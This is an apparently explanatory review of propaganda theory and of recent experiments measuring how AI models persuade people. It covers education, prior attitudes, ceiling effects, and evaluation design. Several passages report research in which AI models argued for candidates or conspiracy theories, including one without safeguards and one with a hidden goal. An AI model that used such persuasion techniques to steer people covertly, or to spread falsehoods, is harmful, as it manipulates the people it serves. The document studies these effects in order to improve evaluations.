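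The researchers looked for people who influenced others by asking panel members whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked their advice on a political question. About a fifth qualified as opinion leaders. These opinion leaders also used the media more than others did, so the researchers suggested that ideas often move in a "two-step flow" from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else.

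In *Personal Influence*, Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea through interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Different women led opinion on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and most leaders resembled the people they influenced. They were often friends or relatives who knew more about one subject, rather than the prominent heads of large groups that Bernays had pictured.

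Joseph Klapper brought such findings together in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He concluded that mass media usually strengthen the views people already hold, because people choose sources they agree with and discuss what they hear with like-minded friends. He added that media can change minds when these influences are missing, as on a new issue on which nobody has formed an opinion yet, or when the influences push towards change.

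Klapper and Ellul agree that people buy newspapers that share their opinions. Klapper sees this as a limit on the media's power, while Ellul considers it propaganda, since the newspaper turns a vague feeling into a firm view and then into action. They disagree mainly about what counts as an effect. An evaluation that records only movement on an attitude scale reflects Klapper's view, because somebody who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however much more active they become. The petition experiments described earlier give Ellul's view some support, because signatures rose mainly among people who already backed the cause.

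### Whom each theory would have an evaluator recruit

None of these authors was designing an AI evaluation, so the recruitment advice in the table is an inference from their claims.

| Theory | Who is most open to influence | Whom to recruit and compare |
|---|---|---|
| Lippmann | People judging events they can't observe | People with and without direct experience of the issue, such as tenants and homeowners for a policy on rents |
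| Lasswell | Depends on a person's side in the conflict | Supporters, opponents and neutrals, with enough of each to analyse separately |
| Bernays | People who follow a trusted leader | Professionals with a following, such as doctors, together with their patients |
| Ellul | For integration propaganda, literate people of average means who follow the news, trust their own judgement and lack close local ties | Heavy and light news readers, poor readers, and people with strong and weak local ties |
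| Two-step flow | Less interested people, through someone they know | Opinion leaders together with their friends and families |
| Klapper | People without a settled view or a like-minded circle | Committed and undecided people, on both old and new issues |

Researchers can easily find supporters and opponents in an ordinary online panel by asking about prior attitude, and two more questions would identify opinion leaders. Poor readers are much harder to find, particularly if the study excludes people who fail a writing test. A panel study that finds no link between education and persuasion would therefore provide little evidence about the lower end of Ellul's range, where he expected propaganda to fail because people could not read it.

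Accounting for the two-step flow requires changing an evaluation's design as well as its sample. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 20 opinion leaders talk to an AI and move by 5 points each. Each leader then talks to four neighbours, who move by 3 points each. The leaders contribute 20 × 5 = 100 points of movement and the neighbours 80 × 3 = 240. A standard evaluation, which measures only the people who talked to the AI, would miss about 70% of the total. Researchers could recruit friends or households together, randomly assign one member to the AI, and survey the others a week later.

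The same design would roughly test Ellul's view of small groups. If close groups protect their members, a participant's new opinion should fade faster after a week among friends who disagree with it. Wartime studies of soldiers provide more direct evidence on group ties.

The classic theories disagree most about people who follow the news closely. The Erie County results suggest that propaganda will barely change their views, while Ellul considers them the most vulnerable to it. Both could be right if propaganda rarely makes these people switch sides but makes them more certain and more active. To test this, an evaluator would need a large group of heavy news readers on both sides of an issue, and would have to measure how much they agree with a position, how certain they are and whether they act.

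### Do AI evaluations cite these authors?

Two recent AI papers don't cite the classic theories of propaganda. The preprint of the 2025 project by Hackenburg and colleagues lists 63 references, none of them to Lippmann, Lasswell, Bernays, Ellul, Lazarsfeld, Katz or Klapper. The oldest is a 1985 paper on statistical methods. For theory, the preprint cites more recent work, including Alexander Coppock's on how information changes political views and Hugo Mercier's on the limits of human gullibility.

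*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also cites none of the propaganda authors in its 84 references. The oldest is Alexander Hamilton's 1787 warning about demagogues in the first *Federalist* essay, and the next oldest works date from 1986. Two reference lists are a small sample, and other evaluations may cite the propaganda authors. But these two papers are linked to the classic theories only by shared questions, so it would be misleading to present either as a test of Ellul or the two-step flow.

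Lasswell was interested in fitting messages to audiences, which AI persuasion research also studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the individual participant added only about 0.4 percentage points to its persuasive effect. This doesn't refute Lasswell, because he was writing about whole nations on different sides of a war, which differ from one another much more than British adults discussing domestic policy do.

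Argyle and colleagues tested message tailoring too, along with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from the 1980s. In this model, people who think hard about a message respond to its arguments, while others rely on cues such as who is speaking. Earlier political research often tested the model by comparing people with more and less political knowledge, which is close to Ellul's question about the well informed. Argyle and colleagues instead tried to change how hard people thought, by assigning some to an interactive conversation with GPT-4 and others to a single message. Their main comparison is therefore between kinds of message, and does not settle whether the well informed are easier or harder to persuade.

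## Does education make people harder to persuade?

Education could make people harder or easier to persuade. It teaches them to find flaws in an argument, but it also makes them more likely to encounter the argument and understand it, which is one reason Ellul thought propaganda reached intellectuals so easily. The evidence is confusing partly because researchers have studied at least four different traits that people loosely call education.

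Schooling is the qualifications someone has, or the years they spent getting them. Intelligence is general reasoning ability, which psychologists measure with tests. Political awareness is how closely someone follows politics and how well they understand it. Researchers often measure it with factual questions about parties and candidates. Issue knowledge is what someone knows about the specific topic under discussion, such as pensions.

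These four traits go together on average but not in every person, so a finding about one may not hold for the other three. For example, a nurse who left school at 16 may know far more about hospital waiting lists than a professor of medieval history who doesn't follow the news.

### Reception and acceptance

In 1968, the psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. The first, reception, means paying attention to a message and understanding it. The second, acceptance, which McGuire called yielding, means agreeing with it. Chaiken (1980) notes that much persuasion research assumed that audience traits matter only to the extent that they affect one of these steps.

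Some traits have opposite effects on whether people understand an argument and whether they accept it. Intelligent people understand more of a complicated argument, which helps the persuader, but they also notice more of its faults.

The American political scientist Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, applied this idea to news and political campaigns, starting from the premise that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics. Zaller (2012) later called the book mainly an achievement of organisation, and traced its key ideas to older studies, including McGuire's. The core of the account is a multiplication:

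chance of change = chance of reception × chance of acceptance given reception

Suppose a campaign promotes a policy that conflicts with most people's values. People with low political awareness rarely hear the campaign's message, but usually accept it when they do. Highly aware people nearly always hear it and usually reject it.

| Political awareness | Reception | Acceptance given reception | Chance of change | Chance of change if reception is 0.95 |
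|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The fourth column describes the campaign outside an experiment. There, the middle group changes its views most, because its members hear enough of the message to be affected but don't know enough to resist it.

The last column shows the same people when an evaluator pays them to read the message and reply to it. Nearly everyone takes it in, so the groups differ almost only in acceptance. The least aware group, which moved least in the campaign, appears the easiest to persuade.

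These numbers are an illustration, not measurements, but they show that groups can rank differently in a paid test than they do outside it, even if the researchers make no mistakes. No single correction factor would fix the results, because the paid test overstates the chance of change almost fivefold for the least aware people, about twofold for the middle group, and by only 6% for the most aware.

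The middle group doesn't always move most outside the test either, because the peak depends on how intense the campaign is. If x is political awareness, from 0 to 1, and the chances of reception and acceptance are x and 1 − x, then the chance of change is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5. If the campaign is intense enough that even the least aware people have a chance f of taking it in, reception becomes f + (1 − f)x and the peak moves to x = (1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f)). When f is 0.25, the people who move most are a third of the way up the scale, and once f reaches 0.5, they are at the very bottom. A paid test can therefore reverse the ranking without getting participants' full attention.

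### Why awareness might help people resist

In Zaller's account, people need information to resist a message. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005), named for "receive, accept and sample", explains that people judge messages by their values, but those who follow politics closely are better at seeing how a particular message relates to those values. For example, someone who dislikes big government might accept a plan for a new agency because it sounds sensible, while a more politically aware person with the same dislike would recognise it as the kind of plan they oppose.

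The acceptance figures in the table therefore apply only to messages that conflict with the audience's values. If a message fits those values, awareness should raise both reception and acceptance, so the most aware people should be the most likely to be persuaded.

The "sample" step offers another reason why well-informed people might move less. According to the course handout *Zaller's RAS Model*, one of Zaller's axioms is that people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come most readily to mind. Suppose a person can think of two reasons for a policy and two against, and a chatbot gives them four more reasons in favour. If they accept all four, the favourable share of their reasons rises from 50% to 75%. For someone who starts with ten reasons on each side and accepts the same four, it rises from 50% to only 58%. Both people took in and accepted all the new reasons,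 but the better-informed person's answer changed by a third as much.

This mechanism depends more on knowledge of the issue than on schooling. A graduate who has never thought about the policy would start with few reasons for or against it, and could change their view as much as anyone.

### Evidence from Brazil and Canada

Barbara Geddes and Zaller tested the two-step account in 1989 using a survey from Brazil in 1972 and 1973, when a military dictatorship censored the press. Support for the government's policies was strongest among people of middling political awareness. Geddes and Zaller's explanation matches the first worked example. They argued that the least aware Brazilians took in little of the government's message, while the most aware took it in but could resist it.

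This was not an experiment, so other explanations are possible. Brazil's economy was booming at the time, and people in the middle of the awareness scale may have liked the government because they were doing well under it. Some people must also have hidden their views from the interviewers, but that probably doesn't explain the pattern. The most politically aware people knew best what could happen to critics, so caution should have raised the support they reported.

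Dobrzynska and Blais ran a less favourable test using a survey of 3,609 Canadian voters during the 1988 election campaign, which was largely about a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The Conservatives supported the agreement, and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it. Interviewers spoke to about 80 different people on each of the campaign's 47 days.

The reception step worked roughly as Zaller would expect. Dobrzynska and Blais counted voters as having received the parties' messages if they knew which parties and leaders wanted closer ties with the United States. 65% of the most politically aware third of the sample knew this, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The researchers had expected the most aware to learn faster during the campaign, but the gap did not grow significantly.

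The evidence for the acceptance step was much weaker. Voters who had received the messages tended to support or oppose the agreement in line with their values and party ties. But this tendency was no stronger among the politically aware, which contradicts the main prediction of Zaller's account.

The researchers also estimated that, among voters whose values and party ties inclined them against the agreement, the chance of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points at the bottom of the awareness scale and by 55 at the top. Dobrzynska and Blais conclude that awareness did not matter much, and suggest that in such a heated campaign, anyone who received the messages could connect them to their own values.

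Looking only at people who received the message is close to what a paid persuasion experiment does, so the Canadian result suggests that acceptance might differ much less between groups than the 0.8 and 0.2 in the table. Suppose acceptance were 0.5 for everyone and reception matched the Canadian figures of 0.30 and 0.65. In the campaign, 15% of the least aware and about 33% of the most aware would change their minds. In a paid test with reception at 0.95, about 48% of each group would. An evaluator would report that awareness makes no difference, even though the most aware people would be about twice as likely as the least aware to change their minds in the campaign.

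The Canadian study measures exposure to a party's arguments only roughly, by whether people knew the party's position. The least aware people who did know it may also have been unusually interested in free trade, and therefore unrepresentative of the rest of their group.

Dobrzynska and Blais acknowledge that one election can't refute the theory, but point out that Goren's 2004 study of 13 cases had broadly similar results. They also object that Zaller's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, terms nobody has defined precisely, so a defender can always decide afterwards that a campaign was the wrong kind to test them.

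### One-sided and two-sided arguments

The classic experiment on schooling comes from the US Army. In the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, the army worried that soldiers expected Japan to collapse soon afterwards. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested two radio-style talks and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Both talks argued that the war with Japan would last at least two years after Germany's surrender. One gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the size of Japan's remaining army. The other gave the same reasons and added some opposing points, such as American strength at sea.

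The 625 soldiers in the experiment first estimated how long the war would last. About a week later, 214 heard the one-sided talk, 214 heard the two-sided talk and 197 heard neither. The table shows the net share of soldiers who moved towards expecting a longer war.

| Soldiers | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |
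| Expected a short war at first | 36% | 48% |
| Already expected a long war | 52% | 23% |

The one-sided talk worked better with men who had not finished high school, and the two-sided talk with those who had. The two-sided talk also worked better with men who initially disagreed with its conclusion, perhaps because they had already thought of the objections and wanted them answered.

But schooling hardly changed how persuadable the men were overall. Averaged across the two talks, the figures were 38.5% for men who had not finished high school and 42% for those who had. If each talk's audience included about 100 men from each group, the margin of error on each percentage would be around 9 or 10 points, so the 3.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

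Hovland and his colleagues would have concluded that schooling protects people from persuasion if they had tested only the one-sided talk, and the opposite if they had tested only the two-sided talk. Similarly, if graduates change their views less in an AI evaluation that uses a single set of instructions, they might be harder to persuade, or the instructions might have produced the kind of argument they dislike. The simplest remedy is to assign participants at random to several persuasion strategies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with eight in their 2025 project, and then to compare schooling groups under each strategy.

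The experiment also provides little evidence about who would have listened by choice, because the soldiers heard the talks during their army training and couldn't turn off the radio.

### Intelligence and self-esteem

Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood reviewed the earlier research on intelligence and self-esteem in a 1992 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). They found that people of lower intelligence were easier to influence than people of higher intelligence. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem.

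The self-esteem result has the same shape as the first worked example. Rhodes and Wood's explanation is that people with low self-esteem have trouble taking in the message, while people with high self-esteem take it in but are confident enough in their own opinions to reject it.

The intelligence result looks more like the last column of the table, with persuadability falling steadily as intelligence rises. One possible reason is that messages in laboratory experiments are often short and simple, and participants have little to do except read them. If nearly everyone understands the message, intelligent people lose their advantage at the first step but keep their greater resistance at the second. The same people might rank differently in persuadability if the message were a long article about monetary policy that they had to find themselves.

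The two results suggest that an experiment can make reception nearly equal across levels of one trait but not another. Paying people to read a message ensures that they see it, but someone who is anxious or distracted may still not follow the argument.

Rhodes and Wood's findings are stronger evidence about intelligence than about schooling. Schooling also changes what people know, what jobs they have and whom they talk to, and any of these could affect how easily they are persuaded, separately from their reasoning ability.

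### What AI experiments have found

The clearest AI result concerns issue knowledge. In the first two studies of the 2026 project, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant traits changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that issue knowledge and prior attitude did (the next section discusses prior attitude). The AI's lead was 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

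These figures are differences between two persuasive effects. Very different pairs of effects can have the same difference, so the figures aren't evidence that knowledgeable people are harder to persuade. The numbers below are invented, except for the two leads.

| | AI's effect | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1, lower knowledge | 15.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Possibility 1, higher knowledge | 12.0 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
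| Possibility 2, lower knowledge | 13.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Possibility 2, higher knowledge | 15.0 | 9.6 | 5.4 |

One possibility is that knowledgeable people are harder to persuade. Another is that they are easier to persuade, whether the persuader is an AI or a person, but the increase is larger when it is a person. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare the AI group with the control group at each level of knowledge. The project had a control group and its data are public, so another team could run this analysis without recruiting anyone.

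The smaller lead does fit the researchers' explanation that the AI won by giving people more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation and lost its lead over them. People who already know an issue well have presumably heard more of these claims before, so the extra information should give the AI less of an advantage with them.

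That volume of text also makes it doubtful that reception is 0.95 for everyone in a paid conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information". A participant who reads slowly might take in only a few of the 37 claims. If so, participants in the experiment would still differ in reception, although the writing screener would already have removed some of those who would struggle most.

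Schooling itself is mostly missing from the results. The main text of the 2026 paper gives no separate figure for it. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the census on variables including education, and their results stayed substantively the same. But this is a weak test of whether schooling matters. Suppose 55% of a sample are graduates, compared with 35% of the population, and graduates move by 3 points less than other people. Reweighting would then raise the average effect by only 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 points, too little to count as a substantive change.

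Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, looked for moderators in a different way. Voters in the US, Canada and Poland talked to an AI that argued for one of two leading candidates, then rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale. Voters who talked to AIs on opposite sides ended up 2.9 points apart in the US and about 10 points apart in Canada and Poland.

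For Canada and Poland, the researchers used a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits participants into groups that were persuaded by different amounts and measures how useful each trait is for splitting them. The traits included education, political interest, political involvement, age, income and trust in AI. In Canada, trust in AI ranked above education, political interest and all the other traits, and people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. In Poland, age ranked first, and older people were persuaded less.

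This is weak evidence that education makes no difference. The analysis was exploratory, and in Canada it used only the 766 participants who talked to the standard version of the AI. A causal forest can also miss the effect of one trait when it includes a related one. If older Poles have less schooling on average, the algorithm might divide people by age and then find little further difference by schooling.

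Lin and colleagues' participants were also unusually committed voters. In all three countries, the typical participant put their chance of voting at 99% or 100% before the conversation. People exaggerate how likely they are to vote, but this sample probably still contains few people from the bottom of Zaller's awareness scale, who barely notice elections. A test in which everyone follows politics to some extent could easily miss a difference between them and people who don't.

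*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied the influence of AI models that weren't instructed to persuade. It asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, three quarters of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel, as a control. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said the AI had changed their views. The main text breaks the results down by political party and initial attitude but not by education. It also compares the sample with the US population on gender, age and ethnicity but not education, so a reader can't tell whether graduates were overrepresented.

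In an earlier paper, *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) extended the two-step account to people who receive two opposing messages. He predicted that politically aware people accept the side that fits their values and reject the other, so their opinions spread apart. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, by about 0.1 points on a 10-point scale, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the control group. This result would be worth analysing again by political awareness because, if Zaller is right, any real increase should be concentrated among participants who know the most about politics.

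### How many people would settle it?

Null results for education are hard to interpret because an experiment large enough to measure an average effect can be too small to compare effects between groups. In the example from the first section, 1,000 participants and a standard deviation of 25 points gave a standard error of 1.6 points for the average effect. If half the participants are graduates, each of the four groups (graduates and non-graduates, exposed and control) has 250 members. The difference in effect between graduates and non-graduates then has a standard error of 25 × √(4/250), or about 3.2 points, which is twice as large.

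A true difference of 3 points between graduates and others would therefore usually go undetected. The evaluator would need about 8,700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If adjusting for prior attitude reduces the unexplained spread from 25 points to 15, about 3,100 are enough. The largest AI projects have had more participants than this, which makes it more frustrating that their main reports don't give the effect for each level of schooling.

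The calculation assumes that half the sample are graduates. If people who left school without qualifications made up only a tenth of the sample, comparing them with everyone else would take nearly three times as many participants.

### Measuring the two steps separately

Even a very large paid experiment would mostly measure acceptance. Reporting on the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues question how far people would choose to continue demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey.

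An evaluator could give participants a short quiz after the conversation on what the AI argued, not on whether it was right, to see whether those with less schooling took in fewer of the arguments. The control group should take the same quiz, because well-informed people could guess some of the answers without having seen the arguments.

The evaluator could also randomly split the exposed group in half. One half would have to complete a conversation, as in the standard experiment. The other half would receive the same payment whether or not they talked to the AI, and could leave at any time. Comparing the two halves would show whether the ranking of the groups changes when people are free to ignore the AI.

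The people who choose to open the chat may not be typical of their group, so the evaluator should measure the average change across each whole group, including those who never opened it.

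## Do existing beliefs protect people from persuasion?

Researchers have given two conflicting answers. One is that people defend what they already believe, so an opposing argument leaves them unmoved or even pushes them further away. The other is that people on both sides of an issue move a little towards whatever argument they hear. The mix of opponents and supporters in a test sample matters much more if people defend their beliefs, because a sample full of opponents could then make a very persuasive model look harmless.

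### Resistance or parallel movement

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants to reach. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on it in 1979. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and had them all read about two studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing, and both said that the evidence had strengthened their original view.

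In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a stronger reaction, later called the backfire effect. American conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had them.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock disputes this account in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). He draws on many survey experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to receive information or not. Groups with opposed views usually moved in the direction of the information by similar small amounts.

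Suppose opponents of a policy start at 30 on the 100-point scale and supporters at 70, and everyone reads the same argument for it. If both groups rise by 5 points, they end at 35 and 75, still 40 points apart. If opponents fall by 5 points while supporters rise by 5, they end at 25 and 75, and the gap grows to 50.

The 1979 experiment can't settle which of these happens. Its main evidence of polarisation was students' own reports of how their views had changed, and people may misremember such changes or describe them flatteringly. All the students also read both studies, so no group saw only opposing evidence. Andrew Guess and Coppock (2020) randomly varied the mix of evidence in a larger experiment on the death penalty. They found no backlash there, or in similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested more than 10,000 people on 52 issues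 and found almost no backfire effects.

People may still reason in a motivated way even when an argument doesn't push them further towards their original view. Someone can dismiss a study as badly designed and yet move two points towards its conclusion. An evaluator who asks participants only whether an argument was convincing would see sharp disagreement between the two sides of an issue, and could miss that both had moved in the same direction.

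### Radio in Nazi Germany

Historical evidence suggests that predisposition can matter a great deal. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and colleagues compared places with better and worse radio reception, which depended partly on the terrain between them and the nearest transmitter. Once the Nazis controlled the radio, their broadcasts increased antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews.

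The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers traced using records of events such as medieval pogroms. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts had a negative effect.

People in those places may have stopped listening, but that alone would have produced no effect rather than a negative one. Some people must have reacted against the propaganda, or at least behaved differently because their neighbours did.

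This looks more like motivated reasoning than parallel persuasion, but unlike Coppock's experiments, the study compared places rather than individuals and measured public acts under a dictatorship. Someone in an antisemitic town may have denounced a neighbour because the radio made it seem safe and approved of, without becoming more antisemitic. A private rating on a survey doesn't depend on such approval. As in the AI petition experiments, people's existing views can affect their actions differently from their attitudes.

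### Opponents in the UK experiments

In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI moved participants toward its position by an average of 9.4 percentage points overall and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. This suggests that opposing arguments don't usually cause a rebound, in which people move away from the position being argued.

The remaining participants must therefore have moved less than average. If half the sample initially disagreed and moved by 15.2 points, the other half must have moved by 3.6 points to produce the overall average of 9.4.

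The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI designed for maximum persuasion could be. They used an algorithm to predict which combinations of model, training, instructions and personal information would be most persuasive, and selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The algorithm made each prediction from other parts of the data, to avoid selecting conversations that were persuasive only by chance.

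| | All participants | Participants who initially disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI set-up | 9.4 pp | 15.2 pp |
| Most persuasive set-up | 15.9 pp | 26.5 pp |

The second row is less certain than the first because it rests on only 500 conversations, but in both rows opponents moved 1.6 to 1.7 times as far as the average participant.

In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to the AI. Between 24% and 34% did so after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

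These percentages include opponents who would have changed sides without any persuasion. Those changes should affect the AI and human results about equally, so the 16.5-point gap the researchers report between them is more informative than the 48%.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who agreed less to begin with. It was 8.7 points for a participant at the 25th percentile of prior attitude and 3.7 points for one at the 75th. The researchers warn that people who already agreed may have had less room to increase their agreement.

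Some opponents could become more opposed even if the average rating rose. If ratings rose by 22.5 points among 80% of opponents and fell by 15 points among the other 20%, the average would still rise by 15 points. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to compare the share of opponents whose ratings fell after talking to the AI with the share whose ratings fell in the control group.

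### Voters with firm opinions

Most people have never thought much about the policies in the UK experiments, so their beliefs may not have been strong enough to protect them. A presidential election is a harder test. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published peer review file for the study by Lin and colleagues, a referee remarks that Donald Trump is famous for inspiring strong opinions that are hard to change.

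Even so, people did not, on average, move away from the AI's position. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 American participants, including 1,063 Democrats and 874 Republicans, to an AI that argued for Trump or for Kamala Harris. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI moved about 4 points towards her on the 100-point scale. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI also moved towards him, but by less. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which should have made it easier to resist.

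But the effects were small compared with those on less familiar choices. In the same project, 501 people in Massachusetts discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and their support moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup. The larger effects in Canada and Poland, described in the previous section, fit this pattern.

This suggests that a firm opinion offers some protection, whichever side it is on. But the Canadians and Poles differed from the Americans in many ways besides how much they knew about their candidates, so the comparison isn't a clean test. The psychedelics result comes from a single state, and one analysis of strong opponents had only 99 people. If they were split evenly between two conditions and their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

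The same small average shift can also come from small changes in everyone or large changes in a few people. If everyone who starts at 100 drops to 97, the average falls by 3 points and probably no votes change. If 6% of these people drop by 50 points and nobody else moves, the average also falls by 3 points, but some of the 6% might now vote differently. For this reason, one referee asked the researchers to look separately at people who had crossed the midpoint.

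### Conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are reputed to be impossible to argue with, because believers can treat any contrary evidence as part of the plot. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it.

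Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of them ended below the midpoint of the scale. The effect was still present two months later, even though the conversation had only three rounds. It also appeared among people who said the belief was important to their identity, the group in which motivated reasoning should be strongest.

In follow-up work to explain the result, Costello and his colleagues found that the AI lost most of its persuasive effect when they told it to persuade without facts and evidence. In another experiment, the effect was similar whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. The later experiments on beliefs about an attack on a political figure, described in the first section, suggest that the method can also work soon after an event, while evidence is still scarce.

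*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. A version of the model without its usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version was nearly as effective. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

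People who are unsure start near the middle of the scale, so they have about equal room to move up or down. That makes the comparison unusually fair, and it shows that the AI's success in 2024 did not depend on truth having a natural advantage. But the experiment leaves out people who firmly reject a conspiracy theory, so it can't show whether a firm belief that the moon landings happened would protect someone from an AI arguing that they were faked.

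### Room to move

Supporters' ratings have little room to rise, which researchers call a ceiling effect. If someone rates a policy at 90 out of 100, an argument can raise that rating by only 10 points, however good it is.

Suppose an AI moves everyone a fifth of the way from their starting point to 100.

| Prior attitude | Rating after the conversation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 16 points |
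| 50 | 60 | 10 points |
| 90 | 92 | 2 points |

The person at 20 and the person at 90 each moved the same share of the distance available to them, but an evaluator who looked only at the last column would conclude that the person at 20 is eight times as persuadable.

This could account for much of the difference in the UK experiments. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the 25th and 75th percentiles of prior attitude in the 2026 project were ratings of 30 and 70. Participants there would have had 70 and 30 points of room to move, a ratio of 2.3. The AI's leads, 8.7 and 3.7 points, have almost the same ratio, so opponents might not be unusually open to persuasion.

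Researchers can't remove this problem with a statistical adjustment alone. If the AI argues for a policy, a participant's room to move is 100 minus their prior attitude, which is also the measure of their disagreement. Dividing each person's change by their room assumes that change is proportional to room instead of testing whether it is. It also exaggerates small movements near the top of the scale, because someone who rises from 98 to 99 has used half their room.

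A better approach is to add questions on which people at the top of the original scale might still change their answers. For example, participants who fully support raising the pension age to 68 could also rate raising it to 70, say how certain they are, or decide whether to sign a petition. If supporters move on these measures as much as opponents do, the ceiling probably caused the difference on the original scale.

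The bottom of the scale causes the opposite problem by limiting the rebound a study can measure. A participant who rates a policy at 4 can fall by only 4 points. Motivated reasoning would lead us to expect the strongest opponents to rebound most, but they have the least room to fall. Moderate opponents, with ratings of perhaps 25 to 45, provide a fairer test.

Ratings near either end also tend to drift back towards the middle when people answer again. Some people who rate a policy 10 out of 100 are in a bad mood or click carelessly, and their second rating will be closer to their usual opinion. Researchers should therefore compare opponents who talked to the AI with opponents in the control group, rather than only measuring how far each person's rating moved.

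### Belief flips and belief strengthening

Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro deals with the ceiling by measuring belief change differently for opponents and supporters. Akbulut and colleagues count a "belief flip" when someone who starts on the opposite side of 50 from the AI's position crosses to its side. People who start on the AI's side, or at exactly 50, can only show "belief strengthening", which on a policy question requires moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

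A supporter who starts at 60 therefore has to reach 80, while one who starts at 90 has to reach only 95. Because the required shift is smaller for people who start closer to 100, they can still count as persuaded. Evaluators need a separate rule for people who start at 100, since they can't move any higher.

The table shows the results for the model version that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The comparison group read one-sided cards instead of talking to the AI. The percentages are calculated from the participant counts in the paper.

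| Subject | Flipped: cards | Flipped: AI | Strengthened: cards | Strengthened: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 47% | 55% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 17% | 42% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 58% | 50% |

The AI did better than the cards with both opponents and supporters on policy and investments, and worse with both groups on supplements, although the difference in supplement flips was small enough to be due to chance. This pattern fits parallel persuasion better than it fits a general rebound.

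The table can't show whether opponents were easier to persuade than supporters, because opponents had to cross 50 to count as flipped, while supporters had to cover half the remaining distance to count as strengthened. On policy, the AI's advantage over the cards was 14 points for flips and 8 points for strengthening, but a different threshold for either one could have made the advantage larger for strengthening.

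Both measures also discard most of the information in a 100-point scale. In these examples, the AI argues for a policy.

| Before | After | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 51 | 2 points | Belief flip |
| 10 | 45 | 35 points | Not counted |
| 50 | 70 | 20 points | Not counted |
| 90 | 95 | 5 points | Belief strengthening |

The person who went from 10 to 45 gave up most of a strong objection, but gets the same result as someone who ignored the AI. The undecided person in the third row would have needed to reach 75. A flip from 49 to 51 may reflect only a slightly different click on the scale.

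The number of flips therefore depends heavily on how many people start just below 50. If an AI moves everybody by 5 points, opponents who start at 47 will flip and those who start at 30 won't. The 48% of opponents who changed sides in the 2026 project also depends on where people started. The comparison with human persuaders is less affected, because everyone discussed issues from the same list.

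These measures also don't record when persuasion backfires. Someone whose support for a policy falls from 40 to 10 after hearing the AI argue for it counts as "no flip", the same as someone who stays at 40. A model could make many opponents more opposed without any change in its score.

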